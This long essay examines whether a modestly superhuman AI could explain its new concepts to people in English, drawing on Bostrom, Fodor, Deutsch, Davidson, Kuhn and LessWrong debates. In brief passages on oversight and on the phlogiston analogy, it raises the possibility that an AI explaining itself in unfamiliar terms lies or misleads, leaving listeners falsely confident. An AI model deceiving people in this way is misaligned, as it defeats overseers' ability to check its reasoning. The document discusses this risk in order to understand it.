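# Whether a Weakly Superintelligent AI Could Explain Its New Concepts to Humans in Natural Language

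## The question and the terms it uses

An artificial intelligence that outperforms the best human experts may do so partly because it works with concepts that no human has. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a system could explain those concepts to people in ordinary language, and about how long people would need to catch up. The answer matters in practice. A system that diagnoses cancer better than any doctor would be worth more if doctors could also learn the reasons behind its diagnoses, as Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, point out. And anyone who hopes to oversee an AI by inspecting its reasoning will have a harder time if the reasoning runs on ideas they lack, which is the worry behind the essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*

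### Weak and strong superintelligence

The answer depends a good deal on how far ahead of humans the AI is, and in what way. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. One week for the jailers is about 19,000 years for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. Vinge called this kind of fast-thinking mind "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. Vinge found it hard to describe precisely, but he compared the difference to that between a dog and a human, and doubted that running a dog's mind at very high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight.

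The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified superintelligence differently in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects working together and does best on tasks that split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

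These forms raise different problems for explanation. A sped-up human mind is still a human mind, so any concept it holds is one that people could hold too. They might be thousands of years of thinking behind it, but they would lack only time. The same is largely true of each member of a collective of human-like minds, although a large organisation can know things that no single member could keep in view at once. Only a difference in quality raises the serious possibility that the listener has the wrong sort of mind to understand the concept. The forms may also not stay separate, since Bostrom thought that each could eventually lead to the others.

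A weak superintelligence is an AI that exceeds the best humans in many fields by a modest margin, or mainly in speed. A strong superintelligence is one whose thinking surpasses human thinking in quality by a very wide margin. This definition of the weak kind is broader than Vinge's because it includes an AI that thinks slightly better than people, not merely faster. Such an AI falls between the older categories, since the EA Forum wiki entry *Quality superintelligence* describes Bostrom's quality form as already "qualitatively much more intelligent" than a typical human mind. People are likely to meet the slightly better AI first, and the disagreement about explanation is most interesting in its case.

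It is safer to think of the AI's "modest margin" over humans field by field than as a distance along a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no such scale exists, because there is no non-arbitrary way to weigh one ability against another. AI systems in late 2026 fit this account. They are superhuman at some tasks, worse than ordinary people at others, and prone to odd errors even in fields where they excel. They also converse fluently in English, so a person can at least ask one of them what it means.

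### Concepts and the conceptual gap

Philosophers do not agree on what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes three main candidates: a symbol in the mind, an ability (such as telling cats from other things and drawing conclusions about them), and an abstract meaning that different minds can grasp. The choice matters less for questions about teaching, because on any of these accounts a person who has a concept can normally do something with it. Schut and colleagues build on this by defining a concept as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge because it helps to solve some task, and a unit because it leaves out everything irrelevant. For example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can use it to pick out birds. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, adds that concepts are recombinable, so the concept of birds used in "birds fly" is available for other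 thoughts. Together, these accounts describe a concept as a reusable unit of knowledge that lets its holder sort cases, predict or solve problems.

The conceptual gap is the set of concepts that an AI uses and humans do not yet have. Schut and colleagues picture human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles. The gap is the part of the machine's circle outside the human one. Their usual example from the gap is move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators.

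Some superhuman feats fall outside the gap because they are just computation. A commenter replying to Manheim in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of chess endgame databases, which programs build by checking every possible line of play. A database may show a forced win in fifty moves that no human can make sense of. The commenter thinks there may be nothing to understand, only a brute fact about the tree of possible games. Another participant is less sure and suggests there may be an elegant way to understand these endings that no one has found. If the first commenter is right, an AI that consulted the database would beat everyone without having any concept to teach.

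The word "yet" in the definition also leaves open whether humans lack a concept because nobody has come across it or because nobody could. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks there can be concepts that humans will never acquire, either because of intellectual limitations or because the sun destroys human life first. Of these two reasons, only intellectual limitations would prevent a patient teacher from explaining the concept.

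The gap would probably be wider in theoretical subjects than in everyday life. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* contrasts concepts of perceptible things, such as dogs and tables, with theoretical ones. Modern physicists have replaced most of what the ancient Greeks thought about the basic structure of matter, but nobody has come up with a much better concept of a dog. A more advanced AI might therefore settle on roughly the human concept of dogs while inventing new mathematics and physics, along with specialised concepts for activities that humans have never thought about. This argument is based on the history of human ideas, not on measurements of any AI, but it makes a uniform gap across all subjects look unlikely.

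### New combinations and new structure

Some new concepts are easy to explain because they combine familiar ones. Hardly anyone has had the concept "red and smaller than a microwave", but a person who knows what red is and how big a microwave is can use it to sort every object in a kitchen as soon as they hear the phrase. A single word for the concept would be shorter, but it wouldn't teach them anything new.

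Angular momentum is a harder case. For a small moving body it is L = r × p, where p is the body's momentum (mass times velocity), r is the arrow from some chosen point to the body, and × is the cross product, an operation that turns two arrows into a third at right angles to both. A student can learn what each symbol means in an afternoon and still have no idea why anyone would multiply these two arrows together. The product is useful because it stays constant unless something exerts a twist about the chosen point, which explains why a skater spins faster with arms pulled in and why a planet speeds up as it nears the sun. Having the concept means knowing many of these facts and how they connect.

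Physicists had worked out angular momentum in great detail well before later generations explicitly developed the cross product, the notation that made the one-line formula possible.

The boundary is not sharp. L = r × p is a combination of older concepts, and one can argue that all invention is recombination by people with better parts and a better sense of where to look. The two examples differ in how much work remains for the listener after hearing the words, which is none for the red objects and nearly all of it for angular momentum. This difference affects how to read the evidence, because Schut and colleagues count new connections between familiar concepts as superhuman knowledge, alongside wholly new concepts. A person who learns a new connection from a machine has learned something real, but this is weaker evidence about concepts that need new structure.

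### Natural language and the language of thought

A natural language is a language that people speak, such as English, including any words and notation its speakers add. English had no way of writing L = r × p until mathematicians supplied one. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes coining new words for machine concepts, as people already coin words for each other. The lack of an English name for a concept today is therefore poor evidence that nobody could express it in English.

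Whether an AI could put its thoughts into English may depend on what form the thoughts take. The best-known theory about the form of human thought is the language of thought hypothesis, which has medieval roots and was revived by the philosopher Jerry Fodor in 1975. According to the hypothesis, people think in a system of internal symbols, often called Mentalese, whose words combine into sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of a thinker who infers the mental sentence "Moby Dick is a mammal" from "whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale". Part of the case for the hypothesis is that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, which is what one would expect if thoughts are made of parts that can be rearranged.

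In Fodor's hypothesis, thought resembles language in its structure, because it has parts that combine according to rules. This does not imply that thought resembles English. Mentalese, the medium in which thinking happens, has no sounds, and people do not communicate in it or interpret it. A mind could reason in well-formed inner sentences even if most of the words in them had no English equivalent. So anyone who argues that an AI could explain itself because it thinks in something close to human language needs a further premise about its vocabulary, which Fodor does not supply. Many cognitive scientists also think that the mind uses maps and images as well as sentence-like thoughts, and Fodor himself allowed for mental images.

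Fodor argued that people do not learn concepts at all. Suppose that people learn a concept by testing a guess about it, for example that it covers whatever is green or triangular. To test that guess, they must already be able to think "green or triangular", which is the concept they are supposed to be learning. Fodor concluded that experience can cause someone to acquire a concept, but not through hypothesis and evidence. The psychologist Susan Carey disagrees, arguing that children bootstrap their way to new concepts through analogy and induction. Fodor replied that her account presupposes the concepts it is meant to explain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the matter as unsettled. If Fodor was right, telling people about a superhuman concept could at most trigger something that their minds were already equipped to form.

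### What an explanation can achieve

People say that a speaker has "explained" a concept when the speaker has stated it in words, when the listener has learned to use it, or when the listener has gained good reason to believe what the speaker says about it. In a good physics course, all three happen within a few weeks, so they are easy to confuse.

Angular momentum can be defined in one line, but using the definition is harder. Suppose a half-kilogram ball flies in a straight line at 10 metres per second and passes 2 metres from a lamp post. Its angular momentum about the post is 0.5 × 10 × 2, or 10 units, but a student who has memorised the formula and thinks of angular momentum as "amount of spin" may well say it has none, since nothing is spinning. Or suppose a puck on the end of a string circles a hole in a frictionless table at 2 metres per second, and someone pulls the string through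 the hole until the circle is half as wide. The puck now moves at 4 metres per second. A student who can work out cases like these without help has the concept, and most people need practice to get there rather than a better definition.

The student also needs a reason to believe the explanation, and a short derivation provides one. By Newton's second law, the rate of change of r × p is v × p + r × F, where v is the velocity and F the force. The term v × p is zero because velocity and momentum point the same way, and r × F is zero whenever the force points straight towards or away from the chosen point, as the pull of the string does. So L cannot change. A student who does not follow the algebra can check the result by timing the puck. A student who can do neither can reasonably rely on the textbook, because many people with no common interest in deceiving students have checked it.

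A person can achieve one of these without the others. Schut and colleagues taught chess concepts to grandmasters by showing them example positions, deliberately avoiding the need for new language, so they were aiming for use without a statement. A reader can have excellent grounds to accept a theorem that a computer has checked but be unable to use the ideas in its proof. Eighteenth-century chemists could both state and use the concept of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, although there is no such substance. The phlogiston case is the troubling one for superhuman AI, because an AI could state a concept fluently and leave listeners feeling able to apply it even if the concept were wrong. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* warns that a system explaining itself in unfamiliar terms could easily lie or mislead.

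### The positions and what divides them

The most hopeful position is that an AI that thinks in something close to human language can explain what it has found, so people would soon catch up, at least in some fields. A related view, universality, is that humans are limited in speed and memory but not in the kinds of things they can understand. Sceptics reply that some concepts would take too long to explain, or that humans are subject to cognitive closure, meaning that a human mind cannot form some concepts however well someone teaches it. Conitzer, writing about how people might instruct a superintelligent AI, expects it to have options that humans "could not have dreamed of", but that AI far exceeds humans across the board and so counts as strong superintelligence. Manheim takes a middle position and is openly unsure, because superhuman chess is still chess and people can follow much of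 it, but other domains may have no such bound. These positions differ on four questions: how AI systems think, whether people can learn superhuman concepts, how long people would lag behind, and whether a listener can tell a true explanation from a merely persuasive one.

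## The argument from thought that is close to natural language

The hopeful position starts from a claim about the form of an AI's thoughts. If those thoughts are already close to English, putting them into English should be cheap, and a new concept is just one more thing to put into English. In steps:

1. A mind thinks by adding items to a stream, and it works out each new item from the items already there.
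2. Each item has a short encoding in natural language, of at most k words, where k is a small number.
3. So any thought, including one that sets out a new concept, has a translation only boundedly longer than itself. A thought of n items takes at most k × n words.
4. A human can read that translation and understand it.
5. So the conceptual gap closes in the time it takes to explain.

The first three steps come from a 2023 comment exchange on LessWrong, under a post arguing that a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it. The post's author doubted that language models, which learn by predicting text, would ever scale up to general intelligence. The commenter who proposed the steps asked what would follow if human intelligence came down to rules for manipulating natural language, since a language model with room for enough text might then learn those rules. Steps 4 and 5 use this picture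 of the human mind for a different purpose, extending it to a superhuman AI with a human audience, and that extension introduces many of the argument's problems.

### What each step requires

The commenter pictured thought as an algorithm that acts almost only on a tape, though the tape is not itself the thinking. In long multiplication, for example, someone working out 347 × 28 on paper writes 2,776, then 6,940, then the sum, 9,716. Each line follows from the lines above it, so a second person can read the page and see how the answer came about. Recognising a friend in a crowd leaves no such record. The claim about the stream is true of a mind only to the extent that its hard thinking resembles long multiplication.

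Human thought may not be close to natural language. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argues that human cognition poorly fits three predictions of the language of thought hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts that thoughts have discrete parts, that a part stays the same whatever role it plays, and that thinking uses logical operators such as "and" and "not". Under the second prediction, "Mary" contributes the same thing to "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". If Lupyan is right, human thought can't serve as the argument's model case. The argument could still hold for an AI that writes its reasoning out one word at a time, provided that the reasoning happens in the writing.

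The commenter compared a short encoding to feeling what to say next but lacking the word. A phrase can usually replace the missing word. Some philosophers think that people's language of thought is their native language, which would make k equal to 1 for humans. Fodor's view that people think in a separate language, Mentalese, does not determine k.

*Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence* gives one reason to expect an AI's thought to be close to natural language. It argues that an AI able to sustain an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep producing more intelligent successors, must have a faculty for concepts and language that works much like the human one. The AI's thoughts would then be suitable for translation into natural language, but the translations could still be long. A modern chemist, for example, would need a long time to explain a catalyst to a medieval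 monk, even though both have the same faculty.

Short encodings imply a short translation of the whole thought only if meanings add up. Mentalese, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, has this property because the meaning of a sentence depends systematically on its words and how they combine. A translator can then translate each item separately and add up the lengths. But if an item's meaning depends on everything else in the stream, the translator may have to restate much of the context each time, which would make k × n an underestimate of the total length.

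Step 3 also moves from thoughts to concepts without justification. Native English speakers use "the" and "a" correctly, but most could not state the rule. A full transcript of their thoughts would contain every "the" but not the rule for using it, because the rule is in whatever process produces the words. A superhuman concept could likewise be in the process that produces the AI's thoughts. The AI could think "this position is bad for White" in English without the transcript showing how it recognizes this. The argument therefore covers concepts only if the AI can set them out as a line of thought as well as use them.

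The problems with the last two steps are less obvious. Counting the words in an explanation leaves out the practice people need to learn a concept such as angular momentum. An explanation also closes only the gap between the AI's concepts and people's that existed when the AI began explaining. People can keep up only if the AI is willing to explain its concepts and doesn't form new ones faster than they learn the old ones.

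### The NAND-gate reply

The post's author agreed that many people talk to themselves in words, but disagreed about what the words are for. In the author's view, verbal thinkers think abstractly and keep translating their thoughts into language. The words help with memory and make thoughts easier to share, but they are a compressed copy, and most of the thinking happens in the process that picks them. The author's evidence was that non-verbal thinking works perfectly well, which suggests that verbal thinkers also do most of their thinking without words.

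This is suggestive at best. People can do some sums in their heads, but that doesn't mean writing out the steps is useless when they do long division.

The commenter replied that a compressed copy was compatible with the original claim, and asked whether the author wanted to deny that abstract thought proceeds mostly by working on its own earlier output, or that the abstract stream has a natural-language version that is longer by a bounded amount. The author wouldn't commit to denying either, but objected to the word "boundedly". Cognition also has a finite translation into NAND gates, so showing that a finite translation exists doesn't settle the question, which depends on how much longer the translation is.

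A NAND gate is a tiny circuit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Engineers can build any digital circuit out of enough NAND gates. A standard circuit for adding one column of binary digits, including the carry, uses nine, so adding two 64-digit binary numbers takes 64 × 9 = 576 gates. At ten words per gate, a description of how the gates connect would be 5,760 words long, or about 23 minutes of reading. Even if the description were entirely accurate, someone who read all of it would very likely not notice that the circuit does addition.

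So the reply succeeds against the argument as it stands, because a bound is nearly useless until someone says how large it is. The author had less support for the claim that the bound really is large. The author knew of no strong evidence that natural language is close enough to human cognition to keep translations short, and took the prevalence of miscommunication as evidence that it isn't.

Miscommunication seems like weak evidence that putting human thoughts into words expands them on anything like the NAND scale. Many misunderstandings clear up after another sentence or two. A calculus textbook of 200,000 words takes about 13 hours to read and some months to work through, and many students finish it able to use ideas that took brilliant people generations to develop. Such a book could not exist if human thoughts needed a NAND-scale expansion.

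But the textbook is short partly because the reader supplies so much. Its author can write "imagine the curve getting steeper" because readers can see and have walked up hills. They can use the words to rebuild the thought because their minds are similar to the author's. An AI can rely on this only to the extent that its mind resembles the listener's, so the success of human teaching is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears.

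### How long a translation can be

Translation length is the number of words needed to state a thought in natural language when a mind holds that thought in its own form. Suppose a line of thought would be 2,000 words long if every item were a single English word, and a person reads 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week.

| Words per item (k) | Translation length | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 words | 8 minutes |
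| 10 | 20,000 words | 80 minutes |
| 100 | 200,000 words | about 13 hours |
| 1,000 | 2 million words | about 133 hours, or a little over 3 working weeks |
| 10,000 | 20 million words | about 1,330 hours, or 33 working weeks |

Every row in the table counts as "boundedly longer". The AI can explain a line of thought in an afternoon with tenfold expansion, but with 10,000-fold expansion the explanation takes most of a working year to read, and the reader will have forgotten the beginning long before the end. The assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute is also too fast for unfamiliar mathematics. The values of k are only illustrations.

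The table treats the cost of translation as a multiplier that the reader pays again on every item. Sometimes the cost is closer to a one-off fee. Computer science has an exact result of this kind. Write K_A(x) for the length of the shortest program in programming language A that prints some data x, and K_B(x) for the same thing in language B. For any two general-purpose programming languages,

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

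where c is the length of an interpreter, a program written in A that runs programs written in B. The number c is the same for every x. However complicated the data, switching languages never costs more than the interpreter.

A physics degree works a bit like an interpreter. It takes years, but afterwards a person can read a ten-page physics paper without needing a much longer explanation. A defender of the argument could say that people would likewise need to learn the AI's vocabulary only once, and that it could then express its thoughts to them in roughly one word per item.

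This improves on the multiplier, but the theorem isn't enough to make the argument on its own. It puts no useful limit on c, and it covers only the length of programs, not how long they take to run. The only interpreter we can be sure exists for an AI's thoughts is the AI itself. If the AI is a model made of 100 billion numbers, reading them out nonstop at 250 a minute would take about 760 years, and the listener would then have to do the arithmetic. A decent course in the AI's concepts would be far shorter if the AI could build it from concepts people already have, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can.

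### Two neighbouring claims

Someone might try to avoid the question of length. *The super is in the equipment not the intelligence*, an essay on the EA Forum, asks what it would mean to call an output intelligent if its maker could not, even in principle, explain it to a lesser mind. On this view, a mathematician whose proof no other mathematician could follow has failed to communicate a proof rather than produced a superior one. Humans could then share any understanding that deserved to be called superior, given enough time and background.

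This makes the conclusion true largely by definition. If an AI designs a drug that cures a disease for reasons no doctor can follow, the doctors still lack something the AI has, whatever one calls it. The essay's condition of "sufficient time" also brings back the problem it seemed to avoid. Sufficient time may be eighty minutes, 33 weeks, or ten thousand years. An AI that needed ten thousand years to explain a concept would pass the essay's test, but no one alive today would live to understand it.

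*A case for AI alignment being difficult* makes a claim that is easy to confuse with this argument but runs in the opposite direction. It says that an AI with general abilities could use concepts from its own learned model of the world to represent any goal that people can express in natural language. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to give such an AI instructions, but it doesn't show that people can express the AI's thoughts. For example, an adult can represent everything a four-year-old says, but not the other way around.

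### An AI that learns from human text and then goes beyond it

Suppose an AI first learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and its developers then train it on hard problems by rewarding right answers.

The first stage supports the argument. To predict what people write, the system has to track many of the distinctions people draw, so its concepts probably start out close to human ones. This may hold even if, as *Updates on 2024/2/3* (thesephist, 2024) speculates, models spend a surprising share of their capacity translating between text and their own representations. In the second stage, little keeps the concepts close to human ones. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the concept behind it has a short English name or would take a chapter to describe. The system may still think in a stream that people can read, but the claim that every item has a short encoding is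 the first to fail, because k, which was small when the AI had only human concepts, can rise with each useful concept the AI adds.

The translation length could rise without anyone noticing, because the AI might keep using English words but give them new meanings. Physicists have done this with "work", "spin" and "colour". "Quarks have colour" consists of three English words, but a reader who knows only their ordinary meanings learns nothing true from it. A translation for that reader is several pages long. An AI's reasoning could look like English throughout and still need a translation many times its length.

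If the AI also moves its reasoning from words into its internal numbers, the claim about a readable stream becomes doubtful too. A program that learns a game only by playing against itself never trains on human text. Its concepts may still be explicable, but the way it learned gives no reason to expect them to have short encodings.

### Why the argument suits weak superintelligence better

If an AI is superhuman mainly in speed, the volume of its writing is a much bigger problem than k, because people's words should fit its concepts reasonably well. If it writes 1,000 times faster than a person reads, its output from one 40-hour week would take that person 1,000 working weeks, or about 20 years, to read.

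People don't need to read all of the AI's thinking. Most of a search is dead ends, and following a good idea is usually much easier than finding it. For example, a proof that took years to discover may take an afternoon to check. So the AI can write up only what worked. This repairs step 3 for a fast AI, because people need a translation only of the result, which can be far shorter than a translation of the thinking.

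An AI that thinks somewhat better than people is a harder case, and how much harder depends on how many layers of new concepts it has built on top of human ones. Suppose that each new concept takes ten words to define, and that those words name concepts from the layer below, down to ordinary English. One layer above human concepts, k is 10. At two layers it is 100, and the 2,000-item line of thought takes about 13 hours to read. At four layers it is 10,000, which gives the same 33 working weeks as before. At ten layers, the reading takes about 150,000 years without a break. A weak superintelligence is presumably one or two layers ahead of people in most fields, and a strong one could be much further ahead.

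A sensible teacher would teach the lowest layer, name its concepts, let the student practise, and then move up, rather than unpack everything into ordinary English each time. If each layer has 50 concepts with ten-word definitions, the definitions for all ten layers come to 5,000 words, or 20 minutes of reading. Nearly all the time then goes into practice. At ten hours a concept, two layers take 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks, and ten layers take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years, which is comparable to a degree course that people do finish.

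Teaching in layers therefore makes the growth roughly steady instead of explosive, so the argument holds for much larger leads than the simple multiplier would allow. But humans must be able to learn every layer, and strong superintelligence makes this much less certain. Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, describes brains as devices for compressing the world. They find what Wolfram calls pockets of computational reducibility, where a shortcut can predict what will happen without working through every step. In this account, human concepts and language are a main product of that process. A bigger brain might be able to hold more of these pockets in mind at once.

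If an AI's concept consists in seeing a thousand regularities at once, people could learn each regularity from the AI and still might never see what it sees. The AI might also run many lines of thought in parallel, each with full access to the others, leaving no single stream to write down. Wolfram's picture is speculative, and people already use paper and notation to handle far more than they can hold in their heads. Step 4 assumes that these aids are always enough, but whether they are depends more on the human mind than on the AI's.

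## The argument that humans can understand anything that can be explained

A translation of an AI's thoughts only helps people who can understand it. If universality is true, people could understand any such translation, given enough time and the right aids. The conceptual gap would then consist of concepts that people have not yet learned but in principle could.

### Computation and chunking

The argument usually starts from Turing-completeness. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Even very simple systems can be Turing-complete. One example is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A more complicated machine may be faster or easier to use, but it cannot compute anything that Rule 110 could not eventually compute.

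The LessWrong author who made the NAND-gate reply thinks that human intelligence has passed a similar threshold. The author argues that people can model any mathematical object, so if mathematics can describe everything in the world, people can model everything in the world. They do it by chunking, or treating many details as one thing with its own rules. For example, they can think of a long run of chess moves as a strategy and a crowd of traders as a market. People can also plan with a new model immediately. Someone who has just heard the rules of a game can start working out good moves before playing it. When a system is too big to hold in memory, people can use pen and paper, so the remaining limits are quantitative.

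The author also thinks that any general intelligence would have to work like this. A mind is much smaller than the world, so it can't model the world in full detail. It can manage without full detail because the world has regularities at many levels, from particle physics to biology to geopolitics. But it can't know in advance what the next level will look like, so it must be able to model whatever it encounters.

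This author rejects the argument from language-based thought, giving a probability above 98% that human thought isn't close to natural language in any way that matters. That is compatible with universality, which is about what a listener can eventually understand, while the argument from language is about how easily a speaker can get it across. People might be able to learn every concept an AI has even if a transcript of its thoughts would be a hopeless way to teach them.

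### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, defends universality in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In a passage that *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes at length, Deutsch replies that if brains lack speed or memory, people can make up for it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If brains fall short in a way no computer could remedy, he argues, then part of the world is inexplicable, and he thinks believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural.

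According to *Book Review*, a summary of the book, Deutsch holds that a good explanation accounts for the observations and is hard to vary. The Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Persephone must spend part of each year in the underworld is easy to vary, since another goddess with another grievance would do just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a better explanation because a different tilt would produce different seasons. Some of the fifty-move wins in a chess database may have no explanation in this sense, so universality doesn't imply that people can understand all of them.

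Deutsch seems to dismiss the second option too quickly. Suppose an AI has a concept that other AIs can learn but humans can't. The concept need not be supernatural. It would look like mysticism only to someone who assumed that "explicable" means "explicable to humans", which is the point in dispute.

Deutsch could reply that the AI is a program, which people could run themselves with enough paper. But people can run a program without understanding what it does. One commenter on the passage uses the example of the Ackermann function, which produces absurdly large numbers from small inputs. The commenter says that with an infinite notebook and infinite time, they could probably compute its value for the inputs 5 and 5 and still not understand the result. Another commenter says they could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic in kindergarten but would have had no idea what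 it was for.

In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel tested how far universality extends by asking whether the 21 to 24% of American adults who can't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip could understand quantum computing. Deutsch thought they could, barring brain damage, but they might have to learn a whole intellectual culture first, and they might not want to. He compared them to someone who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. He also guessed that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could make the necessary changes neuron by neuron, which would mean that apes mainly lack the program. Patel found it simpler to suppose that some people have less cognitive power than others.

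Deutsch's answer makes universality easier to defend but less useful, because a concept can count as within human reach even if nobody ever learns it. He also relies on brain upgrades, arguing that people could use the technology in any faster computer to speed up their own thinking. Perhaps they could, but the original question was whether an AI could explain its concepts in English to people as they are now.

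Deutsch's claim that humans can understand anything that can be explained is still a conjecture, and he does not say he has proved it. In Naval's *Deutsch Files III*, he says he has proved that the Turing conjecture, roughly that a universal computer can simulate any physical system, holds in physics if quantum theory is true. But he adds that nobody can prove things about human-level AI without a theory of it.

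### What any language can express

The philosopher of language Jerrold Katz offered another reason for optimism in the 1970s. He defended the principle of effability, according to which every natural language has a sentence for every thought. Katz regarded gaps in a language's vocabulary as temporary, since speakers can fill them with new words or long descriptions. The principle covers an AI's thoughts if taken literally, but it sets no limit on the length of a translation. The evidence for it also comes from translation between human languages, whose speakers have similar brains and lives.

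Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) makes a more general argument about what it would mean for a creature to have a conceptual scheme, a whole way of dividing up the world, that nobody could translate into English. Much of what the creature said would have to be true, or there would be no reason to credit it with understanding anything. But people understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true by translating it. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Without any translation, an observer has no grounds for calling the creature's noises true, or even a language. Davidson thought that partial failures of translation also require a background of agreement. An interpreter can discover that two people disagree about whales only by establishing that they agree about much else, such as the sea and what it is to swim.

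Davidson's argument is reassuring about an AI that speaks fluent English, because such a mind can't be wholly alien. It helps much less with a single difficult concept, because the AI could agree with people about snow, whales and nearly everything else while using a few hundred concepts in particle physics that none of them can follow. The argument is also about what an interpreter could have reason to believe. Even if people could never recognise a wholly alien conceptual scheme, it doesn't obviously follow that there are none.

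### A debate about explaining goals in English

Commenters on *AI risk*, a LessWrong introduction to the dangers of AI, argued about whether a very advanced AI could explain its goals to people. One of them, Shmi, thought it couldn't, because human language would be as inadequate for the purpose as a chimpanzee's signals are for explaining human ethics. An anonymous opponent tried to prove otherwise. The proof divides the AI's language into Q, the sentences that have an English translation, and P, the sentences that don't, and has three premises:

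1. If language A translates into B, and B into C, then A translates into C.
2. If a sentence has no translation into a language, then nothing in that language expresses the same thought.
3. An AI first learns language from people, and afterwards from people or from earlier versions of itself.

The AI therefore starts with only Q. No sentence in P translates into Q, because any that did could then be translated into English. So the opponent concluded that an AI that knows only Q could never learn to express anything in P.

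Another participant objected that, by this reasoning, an AI that started with English could never learn French. The opponent replied that English and French translate into each other completely if the translator may use as many sentences, poems and encyclopedias as necessary. The commenter Armok_GoB thought this allowed the translator far too much. If the AI's concepts were a hundred levels above human ones and each level made the explanation a thousand times longer, the full explanation would be 10³⁰⁰ times longer. Teaching one level at a time would avoid most of the added length.

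A more serious problem than length is that people learn many new words by noticing a pattern in the world, without defining them in words they already have, as Armok_GoB also pointed out. Children start with no spoken language, so they could never learn to talk if learning a sentence meant translating it into something they could already say. Fodor would answer that children already have an inner language, Mentalese, but the opponent's premises don't include one. An AI could therefore learn concepts from experience that it couldn't have defined in the English it started with. People can learn from experience too, so the proof's failure doesn't show that those concepts are beyond them.

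Another commenter, TheOtherDave, suggested a test in which the AI explains its goals and describes several possible future worlds, and the listener tries to rank those worlds as the AI would. TheOtherDave expected to rank them much better after the explanation than before it, and didn't expect the same of a chimpanzee. Shmi doubted that the AI could write descriptions that people would understand. The test is good because it measures whether the listener can use the explanation, and nobody has to decide whether "goal" is the right English word for what the AI has.

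### Translating a theory and learning its language

The philosopher and historian of science Thomas Kuhn had a better account of what happens when translation fails. He thought that some pairs of scientific theories are incommensurable, meaning roughly that no common language can state the claims of both without loss. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an Aristotelian physicist and a Newtonian one. Both use the word "motion", but Aristotelian physics is mainly about changes of quality, while Newtonian physics is about the mechanics of moving bodies.

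Davidson and others replied that Kuhn had managed to explain old theories in modern English, so they must be translatable after all. Kuhn answered, in an essay from the early 1980s, that historians learn the language of the old theory and then teach it to their readers, rather than translating it.

For example, no modern word can replace "phlogiston" everywhere it occurs. Chemists used it with other terms, such as "dephlogisticated air", that make sense only together. A modern reader can still learn these terms fairly quickly and work out that an eighteenth-century chemist would say a candle goes out in a closed jar because the air has taken up all the phlogiston it can hold.

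So a concept can be untranslatable and still learnable. If an AI couldn't express a concept in existing English, people might still learn it by learning a group of the AI's terms together, with examples and exercises. Rane and colleagues are more pessimistic, and think that an Aristotelian and a Newtonian could not have a productive conversation about motion. That may be true of their first conversation, but Kuhn, who trained as a physicist, at first found Aristotle's physics absurd and came to understand it by working out what Aristotle had meant by "motion". His example may not carry over to an AI's concepts, though, because he and Aristotle had the same kind of brain.

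Learning from examples can also go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Rane and colleagues recall the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's story of a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or a stage in a rabbit's life, and Quine argued that watching the speaker could never settle which. Human learners mostly guess right, presumably because they and the speaker find the same things worth naming. They might guess wrong more often when learning an AI's words.

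### Missing words and missing types of concept

English speakers easily borrow words from other languages because these words usually stand for familiar sorts of thing, such as objects, actions and properties. In *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, Wentworth and Lorell distinguish lacking such a word from lacking a whole type of concept, which would be much more serious.

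One reason to hope that people don't lack any of the types of concept an AI might use is the natural abstraction hypothesis. It says roughly that the world's structure makes some ways of summarising it more natural than others, so very different minds will tend to find the same ones. Wentworth and Lorell discuss a version in which the natural summaries come in a few basic types, human minds already use all of these types, and language can point to all of them. If that version is right, people wouldn't need a new kind of thinking to understand an AI's new concepts, though the concepts might need new names.

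Fluid mechanics could provide a test of this version of the hypothesis. An eddy in a stream behaves somewhat like an object, since it keeps a recognisable shape and travels along a path even though the water in it changes. The hypothesis in this version would be false if the natural description of a fluid included some large-scale structure unlike anything people express with nouns, verbs, adjectives or short phrases.

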